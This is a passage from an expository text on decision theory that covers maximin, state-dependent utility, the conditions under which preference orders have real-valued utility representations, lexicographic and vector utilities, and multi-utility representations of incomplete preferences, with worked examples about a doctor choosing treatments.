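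Choices can reveal these rankings. Brafman and Tennenholtz's *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers skiing to walking when it snows, and walking to skiing when it rains. If she walks when she doesn't know whether it will snow or rain, and we assume she uses maximin, we can infer that she considers skiing in the rain worse than walking in the snow.

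A table of values is also much shorter than a list of instructions. With 20 possible states, an agent could consider any of 1,048,575 sets of states possible, and a full list would need an instruction for each set. With four actions, a table needs only 80 entries. But a table can replace the list only if the agent's choices fit the decision rule, and maximin imposes a strong condition on those choices. If an agent prefers one action given one set of possible states, and also prefers it given another set, it must still prefer that action when all the states in both sets are possible. Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate this with Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. He'll eat an unmarked bar if he knows it is Swiss or American, and also if he knows it is Swiss or French. Under maximin, he must then eat it when it could come from any of the three countries, and by the same reasoning from any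 of six. Maximin ignores how likely each state is, so the Swiss possibility counts just as much however many others there are.

Critics of maximin often use a table with 100 states. One action pays 1 in every state, and the other pays 1,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. Maximin favours the first, which looks absurd. Brafman and Tennenholtz reply that this shows little unless we know what the numbers mean. If they are dollars, the rule may well be a bad one. But if they are utilities inferred from the choices of a maximin agent, then the agent really would choose the first action. This is a good reply for someone describing an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't help a person who already has the numbers and wants to know which rule to use.

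The same two researchers proved that any pattern of choices that fits maximin also fits minimax regret, and vice versa, though usually with a different utility function. For example, a person might take the umbrella when she knows it will rain, but leave it when she knows it will be sunny or doesn't know the weather. She could be using maximin with 20 added to the rain entries, or minimax regret with the rain entries halved. An observer therefore can't tell from these choices whether she is ranking outcomes across states or comparing differences within them.

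Maskin showed that maximin can also be justified by axioms that do not use numbers. Earlier writers had justified the rule by assuming preferences over lotteries, which he found odd because maximin rejects probabilities. He derived it from a ranking of outcomes alone, provided that there is always another outcome between any two that differ in rank. He also applied the problem to society by treating each state as a person. Maximin then selects the policy under which the worst-off person does best, and comparing outcomes across states means judging whether one person is better off than another.

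### Telling probabilities from utilities

So far we have known the chooser's probabilities. Someone who only watches her choices has to infer both the probabilities and the utilities, and expected utility multiplies the two together. The following two people have different beliefs and different utilities:

| | Chance | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, rain | 1/2 | 5 | 0 |
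| First person, sun | 1/2 | 6 | 10 |
| Second person, rain | 1/3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Second person, sun | 2/3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Both people arrive at 5.5 for the umbrella and 5 for going without. The second person thinks rain is less likely but cares more about what happens if it does rain. If all her utilities are 1.5 times the first person's in rain and 0.75 times in sun, the two will make the same choice from any set of actions. Wakker (1987) points out in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* that multiplying the utilities in each state by a suitable factor can offset any change in the probabilities that doesn't reduce one of them to zero.

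Economists call utilities that vary in this way *state-dependent*. The usual theorems that derive expected utility from preferences get a unique set of probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. This assumption is implausible for some prizes. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) mentions insurance for things that money can't replace, such as life, health and heirlooms. A payment may be worth more or less to someone who has fallen ill than if she had stayed well.

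The problem remains even when a person's choices look as if her utilities were the same in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes a person who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Her indifference implies that she gives the event a probability of 1/2 if the prize is worth the same to her either way. But suppose the exchange rate between two currencies depends on the event. An observer who assumes that the first currency has a constant value might infer a probability of 1/2, while one who assumes this of the second might infer 1/3, and her choices are consistent with both.

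This often doesn't matter to the chooser, because she needs only the products of probability and utility, but it does matter if she learns the odds. Suppose both people with umbrellas hear, and believe, a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The first now scores taking the umbrella at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6 and going without at 6, so she leaves it at home. The second scores the same options at 5.7 and 4.5, and takes the umbrella. We could not have predicted this difference from their earlier choices.

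Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed to find out by asking about hypothetical beliefs. We could ask the second person what she would choose if she thought rain had a probability of 1/2, assuming her tastes stayed the same. Her answers would give the umbrella's advantage in rain 2.5 times the weight of its disadvantage in sun (7.5 against 3). Her actual choices give it only 1.25 times the weight (2.5 against 2). Her actual odds of rain must then be half the even odds we asked her to imagine, or 1 to 2, which makes the probability 1/3. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* objects that this method depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If she imagined a different probability from the one we named, her answers would fit just as well, and we would infer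 the wrong belief.

The same paper finds that an approach by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee a unique answer. They ask a football fan to compare lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state, such as a 15% chance of watching in the stadium in the rain and an 85% chance of watching there in good weather. He must also compare lotteries with different chances of rain and, at the extreme, rank watching in the stadium in the rain against watching at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine him actually facing that choice. Ordinary choices between actions leave a separate unknown constant for each state, but these extra comparisons leave a single constant for the whole table. They therefore let an observer separate an expected-utility maximizer's beliefs from her tastes, though she can usually choose without making them.

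Real choices reveal some of these comparisons when people can influence the state. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her chances of survival, which shows something about how she values being alive. Some theorists conclude that choices can reveal beliefs only when people have such influence. Baccelli argues that it can be enough but isn't necessary. Tsakas (2026), in *Belief Identification by Proxy*, suggests adding a second uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the original state is settled. Bets on that event within a single state avoid the problem because both sides of the bet are measured on the same utility scale. Tsakas then uses the beliefs these bets reveal to infer the person's beliefs about the state.

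## When a complete order can be written as one real number per option

The doctor's table already had numbers. Suppose instead that she has only a complete and transitive ranking and wants numbers that match it. She can number six state-action pairs from worst to best, but if there are infinitely many options, there may be no numbers that match the ranking.

### Options that fit in a list

A set is *countable* if we can arrange its members in a list, possibly infinite, so that each one eventually appears. The whole numbers and the *rational* numbers, or fractions, are countable. Every complete order on a countable set has a utility function. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, proves this by going down the list and giving each option a number that preserves its order relative to the earlier options. An option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number, and an option that falls between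 two earlier ones gets a number between theirs. Such a number always exists because there is a real number between any two different real numbers. Any two options get their numbers after finitely many steps, and those numbers never change, so the numbers rank every pair of options correctly.

This method fails for *uncountable* sets, which are too large to list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers are uncountable. Some uncountable sets of options still have a utility function. For example, someone who always prefers more money can use the amount itself as the utility, even if amounts vary continuously.

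The difference depends on whether a countable set of landmarks can separate the options. If A ≻ B means that A is strictly preferred to B, a complete order has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set Z of options such that

whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y.

Mathematicians call such a set *order dense*. For money, the rational amounts form such a set, because a rational amount lies between any two different amounts. In *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, Varma (1989) traces the modern proof to a theorem by Cantor on ordered sets.

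We give the landmarks weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An option's utility is the sum of these weights, counting a landmark's weight twice if the option is strictly better than the landmark and once if the two are tied. If x is better than y, every weight counts at least as many times for x as for y, and the weight of the landmark between them counts at least one more time for x. So x has the higher utility.

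In the 1950s, the economist Gerard Debreu found a condition that is often easier to check. A preference order is *continuous* if, whenever x is better than y, every option close enough to x is better than every option close enough to y. Debreu proved that any complete, transitive and continuous order on bundles of goods has a continuous utility function.

### Survival before comfort

A *lexicographic* order ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties, much as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. Suppose the doctor ranks treatments by the patient's chance of survival and considers comfort only when the chances are equal. The chance of survival, s, can be any real number from 0 to 1, and comfort is either 1 (painful) or 2 (comfortable).

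This order has no utility function. The proof, which follows Dean's, starts by assuming that there is one, u, and derives a contradiction:

1. For each s, the comfortable treatment is better than the painful one, so u(s, 2) > u(s, 1). These two numbers are the ends of an interval.
2. If t is a higher chance of survival than s, even the painful treatment at t is better than the comfortable one at s, so u(t, 1) > u(s, 2). The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, and no two intervals overlap.
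3. Every interval contains a rational number. If we pick one from each, different chances of survival get different rationals.
4. There are uncountably many chances of survival but only countably many rationals, so this is impossible.

If comfort can also be any real number, the treatments fill a region of the plane, and a utility function would have to assign a separate interval of values to each vertical line in it. No such function exists, because this larger set includes the treatments in the proof. Debreu's condition fails here because the slightest improvement in a painful treatment's survival moves it from below to above a comfortable treatment that had the same survival.

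If the doctor records survival in whole percentages, she can represent her order with one number per treatment. She can double the percentage and add 1 for a painful treatment or 2 for a comfortable one, so a painful treatment with 91% survival gets 183 and a comfortable one with 90% gets 182. Even if she allowed every fraction, the treatments would still be countable, so some assignment of numbers would still represent her order.

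A utility function may not exist even when there is only one good. Varma (1989) points this out in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* and criticizes finance textbooks for treating completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function. For example, a thrill-seeker might rank changes in her wealth by their size, preferring a gain to a loss only when the two are equally large. Each size would then need its own interval of utility values, with the loss at the bottom and the gain at the top.

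### Lotteries and expected utility

Probabilities vary continuously, so there are uncountably many lotteries even over a few outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences among lotteries amount to maximizing expected utility. They used four axioms, two of which are completeness and transitivity applied to lotteries. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the other two roughly as follows, where p, q and r are any lotteries, and αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives p with probability α and q otherwise.

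- Independence: for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αp + (1 − α)r exactly when q ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then for some α from 0 to 1 the person is indifferent between q and αp + (1 − α)r.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's. u is unique except for its zero and its unit, so it is cardinal.

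The traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Completeness and transitivity give her a ranking of lotteries over these cities. Continuity guarantees that some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is exactly as good to her as Bangkok, which puts all three cities on one scale. That chance was 3/4, so Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff.

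Independence then justifies taking averages. Suppose she has a 40% chance of Bangkok and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. She can replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good, which leaves her with a 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The original lottery's expected utility is also 0.3. We can reduce any lottery over the three cities to a chance of Cardiff the same way, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher chance.

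Without independence, this substitution may fail. In an example by Maurice Allais, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. The first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. We might still be able to give each lottery a number that matches these people's ranking, but the numbers couldn't be probability-weighted averages of the prizes' utilities.

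### When no risk of disaster is acceptable

Continuity can fail with only three outcomes. Suppose a patient can recover comfortably, recover painfully or die, and the doctor considers any risk of death worse than a certain but painful recovery. Continuity requires some mixture of comfortable recovery and death to be exactly as good as painful recovery. But the mixture is worse if the chance of comfortable recovery is below 1 and better if it equals 1, so no mixture is exactly as good.

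A very large penalty for death doesn't solve the problem. Suppose comfortable recovery has a utility of 1, painful recovery 0 and death −1,000,000. A doctor who maximizes expected utility will then accept a one-in-two-million risk of death to spare the patient pain. A larger finite penalty lowers the risk she will accept, but never to zero.

Independence extends her refusal to treatments that all carry some risk. Suppose one treatment has a 2% risk of death and otherwise leads to a comfortable recovery, while another has a 1% risk of death and otherwise leads to a painful one. If we set aside the 1% chance of death they share, the first has a 1/99 chance of death and the second leads to a painful recovery for certain. She therefore prefers the second. In general, she ranks lotteries by the chance of survival, and by comfort only when those chances are equal. This is the lexicographic order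 again, so no utility function can represent her preferences among lotteries, even one that doesn't take averages.

### Several utilities in order of priority

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, each outcome gets a *vector*, or ordered list, of utilities. To compare lotteries, we average each entry separately and compare the averages lexicographically, meaning that the first entry that differs decides. For the doctor, comfortable recovery could be (0, 1), painful recovery (0, 0) and death (−1, 0). A 1% risk of death with comfort otherwise averages (−0.01, 0.99), which is worse than painful recovery's (0, 0) because −0.01 is less than 0. Death's second entry could be any number, because we only compare second entries when two lotteries have the same risk of death, and it then adds the same amount to both.

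*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains where this hierarchy comes from by sorting the intervals between outcomes into classes. For the doctor, the interval between painful and comfortable recovery is in a lower class than the interval between death and painful recovery, because no chance of making a painful recovery comfortable makes up for any added risk of death.

*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) reaches a similar result with a shorter proof. Herzberg applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to the ordinary outcomes, then adds an entry for each outcome that is infinitely better than those below it. His examples include Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs everything earthly, and wars in which a commander would risk all supplies to save soldiers and would risk nearly everything to win.

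Herzberg also shows how to go back to one number per option if the number doesn't have to be real. The *hyperreal* numbers extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. If I is a positive infinite hyperreal, the doctor can set the utility of death at −I and keep 1 and 0 for the two kinds of recovery. The option with a 1% risk of death then has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.01 × I, which is below 0. So a single scale can represent her preferences, but only if it includes more than the real numbers.

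### Sequences of events

Shakerinava and colleagues extended Hausner's theorem to decisions over time. They start with preferences among lotteries over sequences of events and derive the rewards from those preferences. Their additional axiom, *memorylessness*, requires that putting the same event in front of any two possible futures leaves the preference between them unchanged, unless the event is terminal and nothing after it matters.

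Preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness, according to their theorem, if and only if a vector utility represents them and has the form

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e is the first event, τ is the sequence that follows and r(e) is a vector of rewards. The matrix Γ(e) takes the place of the discount factor. It is zero for terminal events. Otherwise, its diagonal entries are positive and those above the diagonal are zero, which prevents a lower-priority utility from affecting a higher-priority one.

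The theorem assumes that the vectors are finite. Finite vectors are always enough for finitely many outcomes, but there can be infinitely many sequences. In a game where reaching each new level is infinitely better than reaching any earlier one, a player's preferences could satisfy all four axioms and still need a separate entry for every level. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) allows infinitely long vectors and proves a representation theorem for lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes.

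Two entries are enough in the case that interests Shakerinava and colleagues most, where one disaster is worse at any probability than every safe outcome and preferences among safe lotteries are continuous. The first entry, u₁, is the probability of staying safe minus 1, and the second, u₂, contains the ordinary rewards. For an event that doesn't end the sequence,

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)),

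where γ(e) is an ordinary discount factor that may depend on the event. Suppose the future holds a 10% risk of disaster and otherwise a utility of 5, which gives the vector (−0.1, 4.5). If today's event has a reward of 2 and there is no discounting, the new vector is (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 6.3). Today's reward counts for only 90% of its value because a later disaster would cancel it. One odd consequence is that a disaster after a hundred good years ranks exactly level with a disaster today, so an agent with these preferences has no reason to postpone one that is certain to happen.

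In one of the paper's examples, an agent has four steps to move around a small map. From one starting point, going left is safer, so the agent goes left and gives up a large reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right to collect more reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that in finite problems of this general kind, some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting state. Under the more common approach of maximizing reward subject to a limit on risk, the best policy may have to randomize or depend on the starting state. Their proof requires every diagonal entry of Γ(e) to be below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the disaster model that motivated the result. In that model, the entry for safety is exactly 1 because a disaster counts just as much later as now.

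### Whether to keep continuity

The usual argument for continuity is that people often accept tiny risks of death for small benefits, for instance by driving across town to save a few dollars. Suppose someone can either take $1 for certain or accept a bet that pays $2 unless a fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row, in which case they die. The chance of death is less than one in 10³⁰. Someone who would refuse the bet however many flips it required violates continuity. Many people would accept it if the number of flips were large enough.

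A strict order of priority also makes the second criterion nearly useless. Two treatments almost never have exactly the same chance of survival, so the doctor would almost never consider comfort. She would choose an agonizing treatment over a painless one if it improved the chance of survival in the tenth decimal place, a difference no medical study could detect.

She might try to avoid this by ignoring differences in risk below one in a million. But suppose three treatments carry risks of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 in a million, and each is more comfortable than the one before. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each step adds only 0.6 in a million to the risk, which she ignores. But she prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by 1.2 in a million. Her preferences now form a cycle, which is worse than violating continuity.

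A large finite penalty is a better solution when the options are known in advance. If comfort ranges from 0 to 1 and the risks of any two treatments are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, subtracting 1,001 times the risk of death from the expected comfort gives the lexicographic ranking. The same method works for any finite set of lotteries, so no finite record of someone's choices can prove that her preferences violate continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that single-number rewards may be enough in a known, fixed environment, and that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. Vectors are more useful to a designer who has to specify priorities before knowing the options, because the penalty could give the wrong ranking if a new treatment's risk differs from another's by only 0.0001.

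These arguments make continuity a sensible assumption for most decisions, but they don't show that violating it is irrational. Theorists often defend the other three axioms, but not usually continuity, by arguing that someone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. A doctor who won't accept any extra risk of death for more comfort can rank every lottery consistently, but can't represent that ranking by giving each lottery a real number.

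Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) raises a separate objection, about what utility is a function of. Demski rejects the view that an agent must be able to compute the utility of a complete world, described down to the last physical detail. Suppose pressing a button at any time is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. However long a history has gone without a press, one could still come later, so a program that reads the history may never finish computing its utility. Demski would instead assign values directly to events, such as "I press the button tomorrow", and require each event's value to be the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events that make it up. Each event still gets one number, but the agent doesn't need complete worlds. Vanessa Kosoy replied that utility can apply to a description of the world in familiar terms,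 without microscopic detail, and that discontinuous utilities like the button's are poorly motivated because they no longer guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Demski's button does have an optimal policy, which is to press it at once, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example that has none. The first press, at time t, is worth 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever is worth nothing.

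## What a partial order needs in order to guide choice

Suppose the doctor has no test result and can only rank the treatments within each condition. She doesn't know how likely each condition is or how much better one treatment is than another. She can still rule out waiting, because the drug is better in both conditions. But surgery is the worst treatment for mild cases and the best for severe ones, so she can't rank it against either of the others.

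This partial order narrows her choice but doesn't settle it. For her to reach a decision, there must be at least one option that no other beats, whichever treatments are available. If there are several, she needs some way to pick among them. And if she learns the chances of each condition, she must be able to extend the order to lotteries.

### Options that nothing beats

A *greatest* option is at least as good as every other option, while a *maximal* option is one that no other option is better than. In a complete order, every maximal option is also greatest. In the doctor's order, the drug and surgery are both maximal but neither is greatest, so a doctor who required a greatest option could not treat this patient.

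The economist Amartya Sen based his account of choice on maximal options. He pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose "whether or not the judgemental process has been completed". If the doctor keeps deliberating, she is in effect waiting, the one option she has ruled out. Buridan's ass, a donkey, makes the same mistake when it starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Starving isn't a maximal option, because eating from either haystack would be better.

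A finite set of options always has a maximal option, one that no other option beats, if strict preferences are *acyclic*, meaning that they never run in a circle. We can find one by starting with any option and moving to a better one whenever there is one. Without a circle, we never return to an option we have left, so the search must end, and it can end only at a maximal option. Conversely, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the set of those three has no maximal option.

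Every preorder has acyclic strict preferences, but so do some relations that are not transitive. For example, the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar considers each cup as good as the next but still prefers the first to the last. She prefers no cup to the first, so she can choose it. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, and proposes a choice rule called strong maximality. This rule always leaves at least one option if and only if no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. The coffee drinker's preferences contain such a cycle, so they do not meet this condition.

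Infinite sets of options need further conditions to guarantee that some option has none better than it, even when the order is complete. For example, if someone can have any sum of money she names, she could always do better by naming a larger one.

### Picking from the options that remain

Treating unranked options as ties would make every maximal option a greatest one, but it would also break transitivity, as it did for the patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. The doctor would rank surgery equal to both the drug and waiting, even though she prefers the drug to waiting.

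Her record of preferences therefore has to distinguish options she is indifferent between from options she cannot compare. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) treat two options as indifferent only if substituting one for the other in any lottery never affects whether she can rank that lottery against something else. Surgery and the drug fail this test because she can rank the drug against waiting but cannot rank surgery against waiting.

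She could choose between the drug and surgery by tossing a coin, asking the patient or following the hospital's usual practice. For a single decision, any of these methods is acceptable by her own standards, since no available option beats either treatment. She could also apply a second criterion, such as cost. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) notes that economists have explained a range of behaviour with this kind of two-stage procedure, in which people first shortlist the maximal options and then choose among them by another criterion.

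The resulting choices can look irrational. Suppose waiting is the cheapest treatment and the drug is the most expensive. The doctor chooses the drug over waiting because it is better in both conditions. She chooses waiting over surgery because she can't rank them and waiting is cheaper. She chooses surgery over the drug because she can't rank those either and surgery is cheaper. Her choices form a cycle even though her preferences don't, so an observer who took each choice as a strict preference would misread her. A series of such choices could also leave her worse off than when she started, unless she takes her earlier choices into account.

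### One number per option, with the gaps filled in

Robert Aumann showed that a utility function can still be useful when preferences are incomplete, if we ask less of it. In the theory that Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed, the function u has to satisfy two conditions:

- if A ≻ B, then u(A) > u(B);
- if the agent is indifferent between A and B, then u(A) = u(B).

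Under these conditions, a better option always has a higher number, but two options can also have different numbers when the agent can't rank them. An option with the highest number is therefore always maximal, meaning that no other option is better.

For the doctor without a test result, we could assign 1 to waiting, 2 to the drug and 3 to surgery. If she chose the option with the highest number, she would operate. We could equally well assign 0 to surgery, and then she would prescribe the drug. Her preferences don't favour either assignment. If we assigned 2 to both treatments, she could choose either. But if the drug then ran out, she would have to operate rather than wait, even though she never ranked surgery above waiting.

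You therefore can't tell from the numbers which pairs she couldn't rank. If an agent can't rank any two options, every function satisfies Aumann's conditions. Evren observes that a function of this kind extends the preference relation to a complete one but doesn't characterize the original relation.

Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem guarantees that any partial order can be extended to a total order by ranking the pairs it leaves unranked. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) infers from this that any incomplete preference has at least one utility function. The inference holds when the options can be put in a list, even an infinite one, but not in general. For example, ranking options by survival first and using comfort only to break ties gives a total order, but that order may have no utility function.

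One recipe for filling the gaps applies to orders made of separate chains, in which every option is ranked against the others in its own chain and against nothing else. In a chain of n + 1 options, the option k steps above the bottom gets the number 2k − n. The chain is then evenly spaced and centred on zero, and an option that is alone in its chain gets 0. The doctor's two rows are chains of three:

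| | Drug | Wait | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Severe | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The order within each row is the doctor's, but the recipe determines everything else. For instance, it gives the drug for a mild patient the same number as surgery for a severe one. Adding a worthless fourth treatment for mild illness would make the mild row run from −3 to 3, which would put the drug for a mild patient ahead. The even spacing can also lead to the wrong treatment. If 40% of patients have the mild form, surgery scores higher than the drug on the doctor's original utilities, 5.8 against 5.4, but lower on the recipe's numbers, 0.4 against 0.8.

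The recipe works worst when a person has left out comparisons she would readily make. She might rank worlds where everybody has food and shelter by how much social connection they contain, and worlds where she lives in extreme poverty by the quality of the safety net. The recipe gives both chains the same average utility, although she would surely prefer almost any world in the first to any in the second. Before filling a gap by formula, it makes sense to ask whether the person has no preference or just hasn't stated it.

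### Several functions read together

We can keep the gaps by using more than one function. A *multi-utility representation* of a preference relation is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

If all the functions give A and B equal numbers, the agent is indifferent between them. If one function puts A higher and another puts B higher, she can't rank them.

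The economist Efe Ok introduced the general concept, although the idea is older. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) proves that preferences that are "not too incomplete" have continuous representations of this kind. *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) shows that the requirements are surprisingly weak unless the set of functions must be finite.

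Every preorder has a multi-utility representation, including the one that puts survival before comfort. One construction uses, for each option z, the function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to all the others. If A ≽ B, transitivity ensures that A gets a 1 from every function that gives B a 1. If A is not at least as good as B, the function for z = B gives B a 1 and A a 0. This method uses as many functions as there are options, so it is not a convenient summary.

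The order that compares only actions in the same state needs far fewer. Each cell below contains two numbers, one from the doctor's original table and one from the copy with 10 added to the severe row:

| | Drug | Wait | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | (9, 9) | (8, 8) | (7, 7) |
| Severe | (3, 13) | (1, 11) | (5, 15) |

The two functions rank the entries within each row the same way, so together they preserve all six within-state comparisons. Every mild entry has a higher first number and a lower second number than every severe entry, so the functions leave all nine pairs across states unranked.

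Two functions are enough for any finite number of states. Number the states from 1 upwards, let k(s) be the number of state s, and choose an M larger than the difference between the highest and lowest utilities in the table. Then let

u₁(s, a) = u(s, a) + M·k(s) and u₂(s, a) = u(s, a) − M·k(s).

For two actions in the same state, the added term cancels, so both functions give the original ranking. For actions in different states, M outweighs any difference in utility, so u₁ ranks the action in the higher-numbered state first and u₂ ranks the other first. With 1,000 states and 4 actions in each, the two functions need 8,000 numbers to represent the within-state order exactly. A single utility function needs only 4,000, but it also ranks actions across states.

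If the state can be any real number, such as a temperature t, two functions are no longer enough. Every temperature would need its own interval of values in at least one of them, which is the same obstacle that rules out a single utility function when survival comes before comfort. But the three functions t, −t and the utility u(t, a) are enough. The first two rank any two different temperatures in opposite orders, and when the temperature is the same, the third determines the ranking.

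### How many functions an order needs

Chatbot developers usually assume that people's comparisons reflect a hidden numerical score. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) instead let people leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. They proved that the minimum number of utility functions needed to represent such preferences equals the *order dimension*. Ties aside, this is the smallest number of total orders such that A is at least as good as B exactly when A ranks at least as high as B in all of them. The doctor's within-state order has dimension 2.

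An example with seven trajectories illustrates the method. Trajectory 6 is the best. Trajectory 2 beats 1. Trajectory 5 beats both 4 and 7. Trajectory 4 beats 1, and trajectory 7 beats 3. All other rankings follow from these by transitivity.

The method first divides the trajectories into as few chains as possible, here 1–2–6, 3–7–5 and 4 alone. For each chain, it then builds a total order that ranks the chain's members as high as the partial order allows, and numbers the trajectories accordingly. The number of chains equals the *width*, the size of the largest set in which no two trajectories are ranked, such as 2, 3 and 4. The dimension is never greater than the width, but it can be smaller. The method produces three functions in this example, and the first two are already enough:

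| Trajectory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Second function | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Trajectory 5, for example, gets (5, 6), so it ranks above trajectory 4, which gets (4, 3), but is unranked against trajectory 2, which gets (6, 2). The number of unnecessary functions can be much larger. With 1,000 states, the within-state order has a width of 1,000, so the method would produce 1,000 functions when two are enough.

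Some partial orders need more than two utility functions. Suppose a traveller can have any one or any two of three vaccines, A, B and C. She prefers two vaccines to either of them alone, but she can't make any other comparison. Because she can't rank A against B and C together, some function must put A above that pair, and therefore above B alone. Another must put B above A and C together, and therefore above A alone. No function can do both, and the same argument applies to C, so she needs at least three functions. Three are enough if each one gives a different vaccine a value of 3 and the other two a value of 1 each, and adds the values for a pair. With more vaccines, the same pattern needs one function per vaccine.

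Drago and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of functions is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof relies on Mihalis Yannakakis's 1982 result that deciding whether an order's dimension is at most k is NP-hard for any k of 3 or more. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within a factor of n^0.99 of the true dimension, where n is the number of trajectories.

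The result concerns the worst case, but the within-state order has an obvious two-function solution. A designer can also use more functions than necessary, and the chain method finds a valid set quickly once the order is known.

### Extending the order to lotteries

The traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least placed Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Suppose she is now less sure and can only say that Bangkok's utility is between 0.6 and 0.8, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Each value in this range gives a different utility function. She prefers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is above 0.8, and prefers Bangkok if it is below 0.6. In between, the lottery has higher utility than Bangkok under some of the functions and lower utility under others, so she can't rank the two options.

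Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences among lotteries have this form under suitable conditions. There is then a set U of utility functions on outcomes such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where the sums run over the possible outcomes x. In essence, they keep independence and a form of continuity from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and drop completeness.

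Independence is the most important condition. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that it is a poor assumption for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, since how much someone likes more milk depends on what else is in the cup. It is more plausible for lotteries, because a lottery yields only one of its prizes.

The continuity condition in McCarthy and colleagues' paper is that if every mixture of x and y is better than z, however small the chance of x, then y is at least as good as z. The doctor who puts survival first violates it. Let y be a painful treatment and z a comfortable one, both with a 1% risk of death, and let x be certain survival. Any chance of x lowers the risk below 1%, so every mixture of x and y is better than z, but y is worse than z. A set of functions that each average over outcomes therefore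 can't represent her preferences among lotteries, although the set of 0s and 1s can. McCarthy and colleagues prove that independence and this continuity condition are enough to guarantee a representation by averaging functions when there are finitely or countably many outcomes. With uncountably many, they found orders that satisfy both conditions but have no such representation.

If the traveller knows only that Bangkok is better than Amsterdam and worse than Cardiff, Bangkok's utility could be anywhere between Amsterdam's 0 and Cardiff's 1. She can't rank Bangkok against any lottery that gives both other cities some chance, even one with a 99% chance of Cardiff. No such lottery is exactly as good as Bangkok, although she gives none of the cities absolute priority. Seidenfeld and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that the usual continuity axiom is too strong for partial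 orders, and they replace it with a weaker axiom about sequences of lotteries.

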